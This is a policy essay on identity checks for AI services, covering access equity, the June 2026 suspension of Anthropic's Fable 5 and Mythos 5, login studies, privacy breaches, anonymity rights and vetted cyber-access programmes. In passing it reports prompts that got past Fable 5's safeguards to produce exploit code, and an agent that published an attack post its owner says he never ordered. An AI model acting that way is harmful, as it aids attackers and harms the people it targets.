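A provider that requires identification may deter some criminals, but it also turns away people who meant no harm. Access equity means fair access to a service regardless of income, nationality or paperwork. An identity requirement damages it most directly when people cannot pass the check. Others could pass but give up, so they never do what they would have used the service for. Those who pass lose some privacy, because a company holds proof of who they are and can connect it with what they ask for.

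Reducing one of these losses can make another worse. For example, a provider that accepts more kinds of identity document lets more people in but also has more documents to protect.

### People without papers

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half are children whose births were never registered. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, but in nine countries there the figure is below 70%. In Niger the gap in ID ownership between men and women is 20 percentage points.

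Few people go without an ID by choice. In the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, which uses 2021 data, 46% of adults without one in low-income countries cited the documents required to apply as a reason, 44% cited the distance to a registration office, and 40% cited the cost. An agent that fills in official forms might help some of them apply, but they couldn't use it if its provider required an ID.

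An ID rule for AI agents would shut out fewer than the 800 million people who lack an ID today. Small children don't need agents, and many adults without an ID have no internet connection either. But lacking an ID sometimes keeps those adults offline, since about 41% of adults without one say they can't buy a SIM card. A provider that asks only for a phone number may therefore turn away the same people. In March 2025 Anthropic required a phone number from a supported country to log in to Claude.

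Other people have an ID card but no easy way to prove their identity online. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. Even in the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults said they had it. Some people without a digital ID could photograph a paper or plastic card, if the provider accepted that.

### People in the wrong country

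People with valid passports can also be shut out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela, which together have more than 1.7 billion people, about a fifth of the world's population. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, users risk losing their accounts if they connect from an unsupported country or pay with a card from one. Travellers may keep getting an error message after they return home. Google may refuse people access to AI Studio, its website for developers, because of their region or because they haven't verified their age.

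A login-free service can exclude users by country without knowing who they are, because an internet address usually reveals the country. OpenCode does this with one of its free models.

The rules affect people unevenly. Someone in Shanghai can use strong Chinese models instead, while someone in Havana may be limited to open-weight models that their computer can run. The rules also seem to have done little to stop the customers with the most reason to evade them. Anthropic says three Chinese companies copied abilities from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, even though it did not support use in China.

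Anthropic has since begun excluding customers by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company more than half owned by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argues that the Chinese government, for example, can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. An internet address doesn't reveal who owns a company, so a provider enforcing this rule has to ask for more information.

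### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude people by nationality. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

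On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive didn't stop Americans from using them, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it had to do this "to ensure compliance", but didn't say why it couldn't block only foreign nationals.

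Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order throughout. It reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. It also objected that one narrow technique did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. While the models were offline, it trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

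The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the directive as in force from 12 to 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems proactively, help write standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

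A narrow order ended up cutting off every Fable 5 user because Anthropic could not verify nationality. It had accounts, email addresses and payment details, but none of these establishes citizenship. A bank in Ohio may have issued a card to a French student, and an American may log in from Paris. People who favour identity checks can fairly point out that verifying nationality would have kept Fable 5 available to Americans.

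But identity data would have kept the model running only for Americans. An Indian engineer in Seattle would have lost access either way. Without that data, excluding foreigners meant cutting off Americans too. According to The Next Web, several outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and worries about foreign competitors. An order that cut off only foreigners would probably have drawn fewer complaints from American businesses, and might have lasted longer.

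Once providers have verified every user's nationality, a government can order them to exclude one country's citizens, and they can no longer reply that they are unable to. Businesses that use AI may start collecting this information too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. It warns that an exclusion order can also cover indirect use, as when a foreign employee's software sends requests to a restricted model through an API.

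Hiding people's names would not stop providers from excluding them. An issuer could give anonymous tokens only to US citizens, and a provider that required one would exclude every noncitizen without learning who anyone was.

### Contributions that never arrive

When a login rule puts people off, nobody sees the work they would have done. Researchers can estimate the loss when a website suddenly stops allowing anonymous contributions. Wikipedia's block on Tor was one such case, and Wikia, a company now called Fandom, provided many more. It hosts wikis, which are websites that readers can edit. Most let people edit without an account, but the administrators of some asked the company to require one.

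Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that began requiring accounts. They compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for any existing growth or decline. They treated an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. They also counted how many words survived later editing, which is a stricter test of quality.

| Weekly total on a typical wiki | Just before | Just after | Change |
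|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Words that lasted, counted once for each later version they survived | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The login rule prevented about 34 bad edits a week and 208 good ones, or six good edits for every bad one. The increase in new editors is doubtful because it is not statistically significant when the largest wikis are excluded.

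People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the rule changed nothing for them. The number of their edits that nobody undid fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw think that edits by people without accounts had prompted regular contributors to correct and extend them.

Something else may also have changed at the same time. Administrators chose when to require accounts, and if they tended to do so after an unusually busy spell, good and bad edits might both have fallen anyway. Hill and Shaw found similar results when they left out the administrators' own edits, and found no likely source of bias in the discussions they read, but they acknowledge that they can't rule bias out. The results also varied a lot between wikis, with good edits falling on 86 and rising on 50.

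Portuguese Wikipedia also began requiring editors to log in, on 4 October 2020, and seems to have lost much less. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, found "no significant negative impact" in its *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia*. More than 70% of voters had supported the change. Érico (2020), who took part in the debate, wrote that unregistered editors were responsible for 85% of vandalism, some of which stayed in articles for years.

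According to staff figures on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, undone edits were down 50% at the end of November 2020 from a year earlier and blocks of users were down 85%, but other edits were down only 3%. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported on the first nine months. Excluding bots and undone edits, editing was below the previous year's level for six months and above it for the last three.

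Bayer (2021) points out in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage* that the foundation used simpler methods than Hill and Shaw. A comparison with the previous year can miss a loss if editing would otherwise have grown, and many people were stuck at home in 2020. On 30 September, four days before the rule took effect, the foundation had also begun switching on new features to help newcomers. Staff recognised in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Estimate the impact of the growth features on ptwiki* that either change could have affected the number of active editors.

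Hill and Shaw's study is therefore the better evidence of what a login rule does by itself, but it covers wikis much smaller than Wikipedia. A large encyclopedia with many committed editors may be able to withstand a rule that would badly hurt a fan site.

Someone who uses an AI agent without logging in might report a bug to a volunteer programmer or a broken street lamp to the council. If requiring an ordinary wiki account prevents a third of good edits, requiring a passport would presumably prevent more. But whether a login requirement is worthwhile depends on how easily people can undo the damage from bad acts. A wiki editor can restore a vandalised page in seconds, and Hill and Shaw accept that requiring a login might be worthwhile if each bad act did extreme harm. Their results therefore count against requiring a login for agents that read and draft, but provide very little evidence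 about agents that can break into a network.

### South Korea's real-name rule

To reduce abusive comments, South Korea required large websites from July 2007 to verify the identity of people who posted comments, typically by checking the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. People could still post under nicknames. The government extended the rule to smaller sites in 2009, a few months after the suicide of the actress Choi Jin-sil, who had been the target of malicious online rumours.

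The rule had a modest effect at best. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti, of Carnegie Mellon University, found a larger effect in their own data, where abusive language fell by as much as 30%. Occasional commenters changed the most, while heavy commenters hardly changed. That fits the expectation that identity checks on AI agents would mostly deter amateurs.

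In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. The country's real-name law was not solely responsible, since companies collected registration numbers for many purposes, but it gave websites another reason to do so.

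South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly. It reasoned that users had moved to foreign websites and that foreigners without a registration number had trouble posting on Korean ones. The judges also gave weight to the risk of leaks of personal data.

Google had already refused to check names in April 2009, when it switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube. Korean users lost those features even if they were willing to identify themselves. Google had time to build a check and chose not to, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the June order at once.

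### Stolen documents and demanded chats

Companies that check identities can lose control of the documents they collect. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' data, including images of government IDs. The thieves took no passwords, and careful customers had no way to protect themselves. Geudens describes the case in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, an article that campaigns against compulsory identity checks, and argues that a customer can change a stolen password but not a date of birth.

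In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a company that handled its customer support. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their IDs exposed. Many had sent in the photos to appeal a decision about their age, so the people at risk were largely those an automated check had wrongly turned away.

A provider can reduce the danger by deleting each identity document right after checking it, though it then has less evidence for tracing a crime later, and its customers have to trust that it deletes the files. Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated, had told users it would delete their verification photographs, but in July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and ID images from its old files.

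Courts can also make companies keep or hand over what people type. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times was suing it over copyright. The requirement lasted until September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for the newspapers suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them were not parties to the case, and someone whose messages describe their job and town can still be identified after their name is removed.

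Police sometimes demand AI users' data for reasons most people would support. In October 2025 Forbes reported on a warrant in which US investigators asked OpenAI for information about a user they suspected of running websites with child abuse images. A verified name would make a warrant like that more useful, but it would equally help a government find someone who had asked an AI how to organise a strike.

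Some evidence suggests that people read less freely when they think someone is watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Visits had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the revelations and then kept declining. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) found that people also searched Google less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government.

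Both studies measure reactions to news of mass surveillance, which is more alarming than a company's request for ID. Interest in terrorism may also have been fading for other reasons. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI through accounts, so most of them evidently tolerate some identification. The studies are good evidence that people will avoid certain subjects, but not that they will stop using AI.

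### The argument for a right to anonymous use

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets at a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio, opposing a school tax. Some of the leaflets carried her name, and others were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required election leaflets to name the person responsible, and it fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two.

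David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, applied similar reasoning to the internet in a 2015 report on encryption and anonymity, urging governments not to require identification for access to online services. The ruling and the report support an argument for a right to use AI anonymously.

The argument rests on two claims. The first, which few supporters of identity checks would dispute, is that people may speak and read without the state's permission. The second is that some people can do so safely only if nobody can link the words to them. The Supreme Court mentioned authors who fear retaliation or being shunned, and Kaye had in mind journalists, activists and minorities under hostile governments. A pseudonym would be enough for many of these people, as long as the company behind it could not be forced to reveal who they are.

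If anonymity protects speech, a law that demands a name restricts speech, and the government has to justify it. Under Kaye's test, the rule must be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Ohio's naming rule failed a similar test. The state said it wanted to prevent fraud, but it already had laws against false election statements, and the rule also applied to truthful leaflets. The same objections can be made to a general ID requirement for AI, because fraud and hacking are already crimes and most users commit neither.

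Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier because it removes accountability. On this view, a law against fraud is useless if nobody can find the fraudster. The majority accepted that some people would abuse anonymity but gave more weight to free speech. That reasoning is less convincing for an agent that empties a bank account than for a misleading leaflet, which can do much less damage.

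The remaining premise is that people who use AI are speaking or reading. This is plausible for chat, since someone who asks about a symptom is reading, and someone who asks for help with a leaflet is preparing to speak. American law has protected anonymous readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist mail until the addressee returned a card asking for it.

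If the premises hold, a law requiring everyone to show ID before chatting with an AI would be very hard to justify. But constitutional rights of this kind mostly restrain governments. OpenAI may insist on accounts, just as McIntyre's printer could have turned down the job. The argument supports the freedom of DuckDuckGo and Brave to offer a service without a login, but it doesn't give anyone a right to such a service.

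### Does the right cover having a machine act?

Suppose McIntyre had an AI agent today and asked it to help with her campaign.

| She asks the agent to | Does a right to speak and read unnamed cover it? |
|---|---|
| Find out how the school would spend the tax | Yes, this is reading |
| Write the leaflet | Yes, this is preparing to speak |
| Order 500 copies from a printer | Largely, though the printer and the card company may have their own reasons to ask who is paying |
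| Send the school board one objection, signed "a parent" | Yes, if she is a parent |
| Send the board 10,000 objections from invented parents | No, because this deceives the board about how many people object |
| Break into the school's accounts to look for waste | No, this is neither speaking nor reading |

Using an agent does not by itself defeat a speaker's claim to anonymity. McIntyre had a printer copy her leaflets and two teenagers help distribute them, and the Court still protected her anonymity. A person who needs an agent to submit an objection, perhaps because of a disability, has as good a claim as someone who can post a letter, because the right covers what she says, however it reaches the board.

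A person's right to say something anonymously doesn't entitle her to say it 10,000 times. Requiring identification is incompatible with that right, but limiting volume is not, because a provider can enforce the limit with anonymous tokens.

The hardest cases are those where an agent writes something its user never chose to say. The owner of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. If that is true, the post wasn't something the owner wanted to say, and it is hard to see whose right to speak anonymously would protect it. An owner who claims such a post as their own speech in order to stay anonymous should also have to accept responsibility for it.

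### How supporters of checks reply

Some supporters of identity requirements answer that providers can know users' names without making them public. South Korea tried this, but the names were still stored where thieves could find them, as the breach at Nate and Cyworld showed. Untraceable tokens would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't give investigators the names that many supporters want them to have.

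They can also argue that anonymous abuse silences people. A woman who stops posting after a flood of threats has lost her freedom to speak too, even though no government censored her. This is a strong reply because it also appeals to free speech. Its strength depends on how much abuse identity checks prevent, and the Korean figures suggest that the worst offenders continue despite them.

Supporters of identity requirements argue that AI should be no different from banks and phone companies, which already identify their customers. The comparison with banks is a good reason to check people whose agents move money. The comparison with phones is weaker. Kaye opposed compulsory registration of SIM cards as well, and it seems to exclude people, since 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card.

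Another reply is that governments should give everyone an ID instead of designing services around people who lack one. The World Bank's estimate of the number of people without an ID has fallen from 850 million in 2021, but at that pace it would take nearly 50 years for everyone to have one.

Supporters have a stronger case when they require identification only for the most advanced abilities. The McIntyre majority left open the possibility of a more limited identification requirement, and hacking isn't speech in any ordinary sense. But even limited identity rules can shut out people who want the tools for defence. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in software. When access to it began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners on 30 June.

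## Identity checks by AI companies and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for a passport or a driving licence, and both vet people who want fewer safeguards on hacking work. China requires AI companies to identify their users, while most laws and bills elsewhere concern users' ages.

### What a check establishes

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where laws against money laundering require banks to find out who their customers are. Online, the customer photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the name, date of birth and expiry date. The customer then takes a live selfie, sometimes turning their head or blinking to show that the camera isn't pointed at a photograph, and the software compares the face with the portrait on the document. If both checks succeed, the company has good evidence that the document is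 real and that its owner was in front of the camera that day.

A one-time identity check doesn't show who will use the account later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving an identity once from controlling later logins, which a company can do with a physical security key. Even with both, a company can't tell whether the account's owner is typing for themselves or passing on someone else's instructions.

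A check on an organisation may identify only one of the people who use its account. A contributor to *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, got an organisation approved by adding a new owner, who showed a Canadian passport.

An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". Both a programmer who wants to repair a program and a thief who plans to attack one might send this request, and both may have valid passports.

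### OpenAI's rule for developers

OpenAI introduced its first formal check for developers in April 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reports that an organisation had to present a government ID from a supported country to use certain future models through the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The rule followed OpenAI's announcement that it would remove some accounts belonging to users in China and North Korea, according to *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025).

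OpenAI now lets a person verify only one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification* page, and repeated attempts may get them blocked. It may also ask for a company's registration documents and tax number. The checks apply to certain products, features, models and programmes, which the page doesn't list in full. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

### Checks on ordinary users

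Personal users of ChatGPT may also have to show ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains only that the company "occasionally" needs more information to make sure users are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

*AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes a system that OpenAI introduced in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age and when it is active. ChatGPT then restricts what it shows to users the system judges to be minors. An adult misjudged as a minor can lift the restriction by sending an ID and a live selfie to Persona, an outside company, which tells OpenAI only that the person is an adult.

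Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, also through Persona. The two companies' requirements are similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Passports, driving licences, national and state ID cards, residence permits, work permits | Passports, driving licences, national and state ID cards |
| Refuses | Scans, screenshots, digital IDs, student and company cards, temporary paper IDs | The same |
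| May also ask for | A selfie; business records | A live selfie; business records |

The companies' refusal to accept digital IDs is odd. The issuing authority signs a digital driving licence cryptographically, so it can be harder to forge than a plastic card shown to a camera. Some digital licences can also confirm that the holder is over 18 without revealing anything else. Accepting only physical documents spares the companies from supporting many national systems, but customers then have to show everything printed on the card.

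Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images, but it can view them through Persona's system, for example when someone appeals. Anthropic also decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it, and will disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. The arrangement resembles identity escrow, except that Anthropic can open the record itself.

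On 8 July 2026, Anthropic introduced a new privacy policy for its Free, Pro and Max plans. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, Anthropic may collect an image of the user's ID, the ID number and date of birth, a photo or video of the user, and a template of the user's facial geometry. The policy doesn't apply to business plans.

### Does an agent's task trigger a check?

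Press accounts of the July policy disagree about whom it affects. Huxiu predicted that complex agent tasks would probably trigger a check, and that Anthropic would widen the checks as those tasks became more complex. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that company spokesperson Michael Aciman told TechCrunch the change concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

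Anthropic's pages don't fully support either account. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* covers agent tasks and identity data under separate headings, without connecting them. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the text on agents concerns the data that Claude exchanges with other companies' services. But Anthropic's help page goes further than its spokesperson did. Under that page, users may be asked for ID when they open "certain capabilities" or during "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic doesn't name the capabilities, so they could include some agent tasks.

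The policy also describes verification as a choice without stating the consequences of declining, as Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, points out. Under European data protection law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without negative consequences.

Anthropic published its new policy on identity checks on 8 June, a day before it released Fable 5 and four days before the US government's order against foreign users. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic wanted the checks so that it could restore Fable 5 after the order, but the dates make that unlikely as the reason for the policy. A driving licence also usually doesn't establish nationality, so it wouldn't have helped much.

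### Vetted access for security work

The companies are much more specific about hacking. Their ordinary models refuse many requests that might help an attacker, which also obstructs people who test and repair software for a living. In February 2026 OpenAI began a programme that relaxes these refusals for people it has vetted. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of the programme, now called Daybreak, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has a similar one, the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers on 6 October 2026.

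| Level | Who may apply | What it permits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models | For individuals, a paid plan, an ID check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and models specialised for hacking | Separate approval and stronger verification |
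| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | A paid plan or account, an ID or business check, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Proof of security work, background checks and controls on devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | All of the above, plus a review in collaboration with the US government |

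The higher levels depend more on evidence of what the applicant does than on identity. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised qualifications, public information about its services, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

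Both companies also try to control what happens after approval. OpenAI required existing individual members to register a physical key by 1 October 2026. From 15 December, Anthropic will ban long-lived API keys in its lowest tier, a sensible step given that a hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen ones. Anthropic requires members, except some organisations, to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It also makes security firms apply separately before they use the programme on customers' behalf, and doesn't yet approve any product whose customers can send their own instructions to the model. This last rule is aimed at the main weakness of any account check, that an approved person can let others in.

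### What the law requires

The laws and proposals differ in whether they require a name, an age or only an account.

| Place and measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China, rules on "deep synthesis" | Providers verify users' real identities | In force since 10 January 2023 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Providers sign service agreements with registered users | In force since 15 August 2023 |
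| United States, GUARD Act | Accounts and age checks for chatbot users | Bill introduced on 28 October 2025, not law |
| United States, cloud customer rule | Cloud companies identify foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final when the Biden administration left office |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | Effective age checks on services that allow pornography and some other harmful material | Children's safety duties in force since 25 July 2025 |
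| European Union, Digital Services Act | Online platforms protect minors, with age checks recommended in some cases | Guidelines issued on 14 July 2025 |

China has the clearest legal requirement to identify users. Its deep synthesis rules cover software that generates text, images, sound or video, including chatbots. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or ID card number, and may not let unverified users publish anything through the service. A phone number is usually enough, because China requires people to register SIM cards under their real names. The phone company can therefore identify a user even if they never show the AI company a document.

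The later measures on generative AI are less strict than many summaries suggest. An April 2023 draft would have required every provider to collect users' real identities. The final text dropped that requirement, but the older rules still apply.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act after parents told Congress that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. As introduced, it would require companies to make every chatbot user open an account and to verify each user's age by a stronger method than asking for a birth date. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners verified their ages. The bill defines chatbots broadly, so it would end login-free chat at companies such as DuckDuckGo and Brave, even for adults asking for a recipe. If Congress doesn't pass it before a new Congress begins in January 2027,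 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, because states may keep such material from children. A law requiring age checks for all AI conversations would be harder to defend on that ground, because most of what chatbots tell adults is also lawful for children to read.

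The cloud proposal applies to people who rent computers, so it could reach those who run open-weight models on rented machines. A rule about logins would miss them. President Trump ordered the proposal in January 2021, and the Commerce Department published a draft three years later. Cloud companies would have to record foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. To find out which customers were foreign, they would have to question Americans too.

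British and European rules on identity checks are mainly meant to protect children. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In November 2024, Ofcom said that the act covers chatbots that search several websites or let people share content with other users. Ofcom accepts age checks that don't reveal a user's name, such as estimating age from a face.

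The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to keep them safe, but states that platforms need not process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Huxiu therefore overstates the law when it presents age assurance as a plain requirement. The European Commission's guidelines recommend age checks for high-risk services such as pornography. The Commission also published a design for an app that, much like an anonymous token, proves its holder is over 18 and reveals nothing else.

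The law generally doesn't require adults in Britain or the EU to give their name to use an AI agent. Even the GUARD Act would require companies to check only a user's age, although many would probably find it simplest to collect a document that also shows the user's name.

### The case for checking the strongest abilities

The best argument for identity checks concerns hacking. OpenAI points out that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Refusing all such requests would leave defenders without help, and granting them all would help criminals, so the provider has to look at who is asking.

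Identity checks do less here than their supporters often suppose. They let a provider keep safeguards strict for everyone else without shutting out the people who repair software. The standard safeguards, not the checks, block an attacker who never applies to Daybreak. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The writer thought that the block had been right and that early approvals depended on public work connected with a specific organisation.

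Identity checks are most likely to deter misuse by people a provider has approved. A professional tester who has given an employer's name and passed a background check has a career to lose, and the records would correctly identify them. Professional criminals have much less to fear from these checks, as with other identity checks.

An identity check can also make a ban last. A banned user can open another free account with a new email address, but few people can obtain a second passport in a different name. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person should work much better for this than its original rule, which would have let someone verify another organisation with the same ID after 90 days. However, the company or its contractor has to keep some record of each person, because it can't recognise someone who comes back if it has deleted the ID number and the face data.

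OpenAI also argues that checks are fair because "strong KYC and identity verification" give it objective criteria, so it doesn't have to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. At best, this is true only of the lowest level of access. OpenAI reviews each application to Daybreak and considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. A student with a genuine passport but no published work may be less persuasive than a well-known firm, and may also be unable to pay for the required plan.

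### Bought identities, shared accounts and mistakes

The argument against identity checks is that determined people can get past them, and they sometimes reject honest users. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check using a computer-generated image of an identity document from OnlyFake, a service that sold such images for $15. Requiring live selfies and banning scans makes this harder, but doesn't stop people who complete the check on someone else's behalf, or criminals who use a copied verification page to relay a victim's responses to the real one.

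A physical key protects an account from thieves, because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in, but it doesn't stop the owner from sharing access. The owner can log in with the key and pass other people's requests to the model, much as a reseller did in the orthopoxvirus case. OpenAI bans this in Daybreak, but it can enforce the ban only if it monitors what the account does.

Fake credentials are harder to obtain than fake faces. To get Red Team Access, an impostor would have to invent or take over a firm with a history, qualified staff and a believable client. A government could do that, and some would think it worth the trouble. Most criminals would probably use an open-weight model or try to trick an ordinary one.

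Identity checks sometimes approve or reject people by mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue members. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and asked members to apply again with no promise of approval. Applicants who fail may have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. An applicant posting as ryanlldridge on OpenAI's forum reported failing because of how the ID had been photographed, then finding that the organisation could not try again.

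Such errors matter more as a check covers more people. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of honest applicants, for example, a programme with 10,000 applicants would turn away about 100 of them, few enough for staff to review each case. A provider checking 100 million ordinary users would turn away about a million. This is a strong reason to limit checks to a few dangerous abilities, where there are fewer applicants and each approval matters more.

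### The missing measurement

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measurement of how its identity checks affect abuse. OpenAI's April announcement gives the size of its programme and reports that Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious ones. Those fixes suggest that defenders benefit from capable models, but they don't show what the identity checks added. The announcement has no figures for attacks prevented or accounts banned.

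Google reported a rise in underground prices for illicit accounts in 2026. The rise is indirect evidence that identity checks are making accounts harder to get, but growing demand could also explain it. Before-and-after figures exist for South Korea's real-name rule, but they measured rude comments, which are a poor guide to hacking.

The companies could better test whether these checks work by using data they already hold. OpenAI required verification for some API models and not others, so it could compare how often it banned accounts for misusing each group before and after April 2025. It would have to allow for the models' different abilities and for abusers who moved to an unrestricted model. The comparison would be harder for Anthropic because it sends some ID requests to accounts it already suspects. Its verified users might therefore be banned more often than other users even if the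 checks were working.

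## Giving the agent its own identity

When OpenAI or Anthropic checks a customer's identity, it does not share the result with the websites the customer's agent visits. If a cloud agent books a check-up, the dentist receives the same request from the same IP addresses whether the user showed the company a passport or only gave an email address. Several proposals would therefore give the agent its own credential to show to the websites and services it uses.

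These proposals would make some abilities identity-bound, meaning that an agent could use them only under the identity of a known person, organisation or registered agent. A provider can bind the user, as OpenAI does when it asks for ID before relaxing its refusals on hacking. Binding the agent means giving the software a credential that other parties can check. Either can happen without the other. A verified customer's agent may arrive at a website without a credential, while a hobbyist's agent may sign every request with a homemade key, which proves that the same agent has returned but not who runs it.

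Self-generated keys are as easy to replace as free email accounts. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) build agents' identities on such keys, but they assume that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost, and they add a signed link to a responsible human. They would also record a fingerprint of the agent's model and usual behaviour to reveal whether someone has secretly swapped the model.

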